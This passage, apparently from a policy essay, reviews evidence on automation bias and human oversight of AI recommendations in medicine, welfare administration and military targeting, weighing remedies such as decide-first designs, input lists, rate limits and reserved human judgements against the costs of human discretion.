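Long use of AI can weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it.

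A drop of six percentage points matters because doctors can remove these growths before they become cancer. But the researchers did not assign patients or centres at random, so a change in workload or the mix of patients could explain some of the difference. The result also covers a visual skill over a few months, and we can't tell from it whether the skill comes back with practice.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry that relying on AI could similarly weaken the judgement of military commanders, who develop it through practice. They propose that officers keep written accounts of their reasoning, take part in exercises that challenge it, and stay able to work without AI. They do not measure any loss of judgement, and doing so would be hard because an army cannot count the political objections its officers failed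 to think of in the way a hospital can count adenomas.

If such skills do fade, the stop button or similar control that Article 14 requires becomes less useful, because stopping a system helps only if the staff can still do the work without it.

### Changing what reviewers see

Evidence for the obvious remedy, explaining the AI's recommendation, is disappointing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

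A different display worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

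The trial tested both cues together, so the result could come from either. The traffic light also requires an organisation to run three more models for every case. It is most useful when the models make different mistakes. If none of them has the ally's warning, all three may rate the headquarters highly, and the green light could make the officer less likely to mention the warning.

A reviewer with a separate source of facts can check the data behind a recommendation, as well as whether the recommendation follows from it. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County, where call workers caught faulty scores partly because they could still open the county's own records. The office happened to work this way, and the effect wasn't tested in a trial. Staff also need time to look at the second source. Article 14's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match does not guarantee this benefit,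 because both can look at the same poor photograph.

A rule can require reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's, so that they cannot simply adopt its answer. An officer who does this might also remember the ally's warning before a ranked list narrows the question to military value.

Making an estimate before seeing an AI's advice does not always protect people from being misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, and then saw the AI's advice. In 560 assessments, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times and a wrong one to a correct one 29 times. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion.

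Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also has drawbacks. When Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a view first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared simple explanations with designs that made people think before accepting an answer, for example by having them decide first or wait for the AI's advice. The designs that made people think reduced reliance on wrong answers, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. An office that adopted such a design would probably face pressure from its staff to remove it.

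Green discusses a court ruling that required something like a list of what an AI system has not considered. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as the report came with written warnings about the score's limitations. A general warning gives a judge a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

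A list of the inputs is more useful because the reader can tell which facts are new. Such a list helped participants in Balakrishnan and colleagues' forecasting experiment. Developers can also make a list of inputs complete, whereas listing everything they left out would require the foresight they lacked. For the targeting system, a line stating that it uses no diplomatic information might prompt an officer to open the folder on the desk.

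Limiting the rate of decisions gives reviewers time to consult other sources and form a view. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, cites an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a faulty AI. If people would otherwise have followed it half the time, tripling the odds would raise that to three-quarters. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct judgement about 7 per cent of the time with or without time pressure, but when they did, time pressure appeared to make their estimates less accurate.

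Both results concern the time for a single decision, so they don't show what happens when a team's daily number of decisions is capped. The team might spend the extra time on more paperwork. The drawback of a cap is clearer, since every case above the limit has to wait.

### Deciding in advance which judgements stay human

Summers does not believe armed forces can keep their present form of oversight while AI selects targets at machine speed. He wants them to redesign it rather than abandon it. The closest precedent he gives is automated air defence, which can complete an attack without human intervention, but only in a narrow range of situations and using parameters that people set beforehand. AI that combines intelligence and ranks targets across a whole war is not limited to such a narrow range.

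He therefore wants allied governments to agree on which judgements should remain human before they fully integrate these systems, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. It is probably easier to keep a judgement human before a government has built war plans that depend on automating it.

Governments could reserve certain types of case for a person to decide, such as nuclear launches or strikes in particular towns. This rule is simple to follow, but it only covers types that somebody has foreseen. Governments could also require a policy adviser to answer "should we?" for every target, which would let the adviser raise an objection that nobody had put on a list.

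Reserving a question takes much more time. Suppose a headquarters has ten policy advisers who each work ten hours a day. With 3,000 targets a day, they have two minutes for each one, which is too little to telephone an ally. With 100 targets a day, they have an hour for each. A force that adopts the second arrangement therefore needs to limit the rate of decisions or have far more advisers. There is no direct evidence on how well either arrangement works with AI targeting.

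Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests how AI could support such judgements in US government agencies. He argues that agencies need expertise to handle complex problems, but this expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to understand. AI could help by translating technical material and identifying the assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision. This would clarify the value choice while leaving officials to make it and answer for it.

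Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system that records its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule a system applies, the agency would have to go through a new procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. In the coalition example, a minister could see from the file that the software gives coalition unity no weight. Changing that would then be treated as a policy change that somebody has to approve, instead of a software update.

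Such a file would still contain only the choices its authors recognised, and an AI system that picks out the important assumptions for a minister can leave out the most important one.

### The case against human discretion

Every arrangement that gives people more say also lets their differences affect the result. Two claimants in the same circumstances may get different decisions because one reviewer is stricter, or because of something irrelevant, as when bail judges released fewer people after an arrest in an unrelated case. A fixed rule treats identical files identically, outsiders can test it on thousands of cases, and one correction applies to everyone. People who depend on a decision also need to be able to predict it.

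Review takes time as well. Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 claims a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every claim would take 21 people working eight-hour days. An office with seven reviewers could handle 336 a day, and after ten days more than 6,600 people would be waiting for money they may need for rent. If the software is right about nearly all the claims, the delay could easily do more harm than its errors.

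Procedure can slow down policy. Caputo describes how a recent revision of the US limit on fine particle pollution took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble to the new rule. Green's two stages of justification and public approval could add similar delays to each new algorithm, including ones that would outperform the officials they assist.

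These are good reasons not to require a person in every decision, particularly where cases are numerous and similar and mistakes are easy to reverse. These reasons are weaker where the objective leaves something out, because a consistent system repeats the omission. The targeting software, for example, would choose the headquarters on every run. Software is also not always consistent. In Jensen and colleagues' nuclear scenarios, language models gave different answers to identical questions.

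Two claimants can also have identical files even though one missed an appointment out of carelessness and the other because of a hospital stay that nobody recorded. The welfare office could approve routine claims automatically and use its seven reviewers for proposed refusals and for claimants who dispute what their files contain. Those claimants often know the missing fact and have a strong reason to mention it. The queue would be much shorter, but the office would still fail people who do not know they can object.
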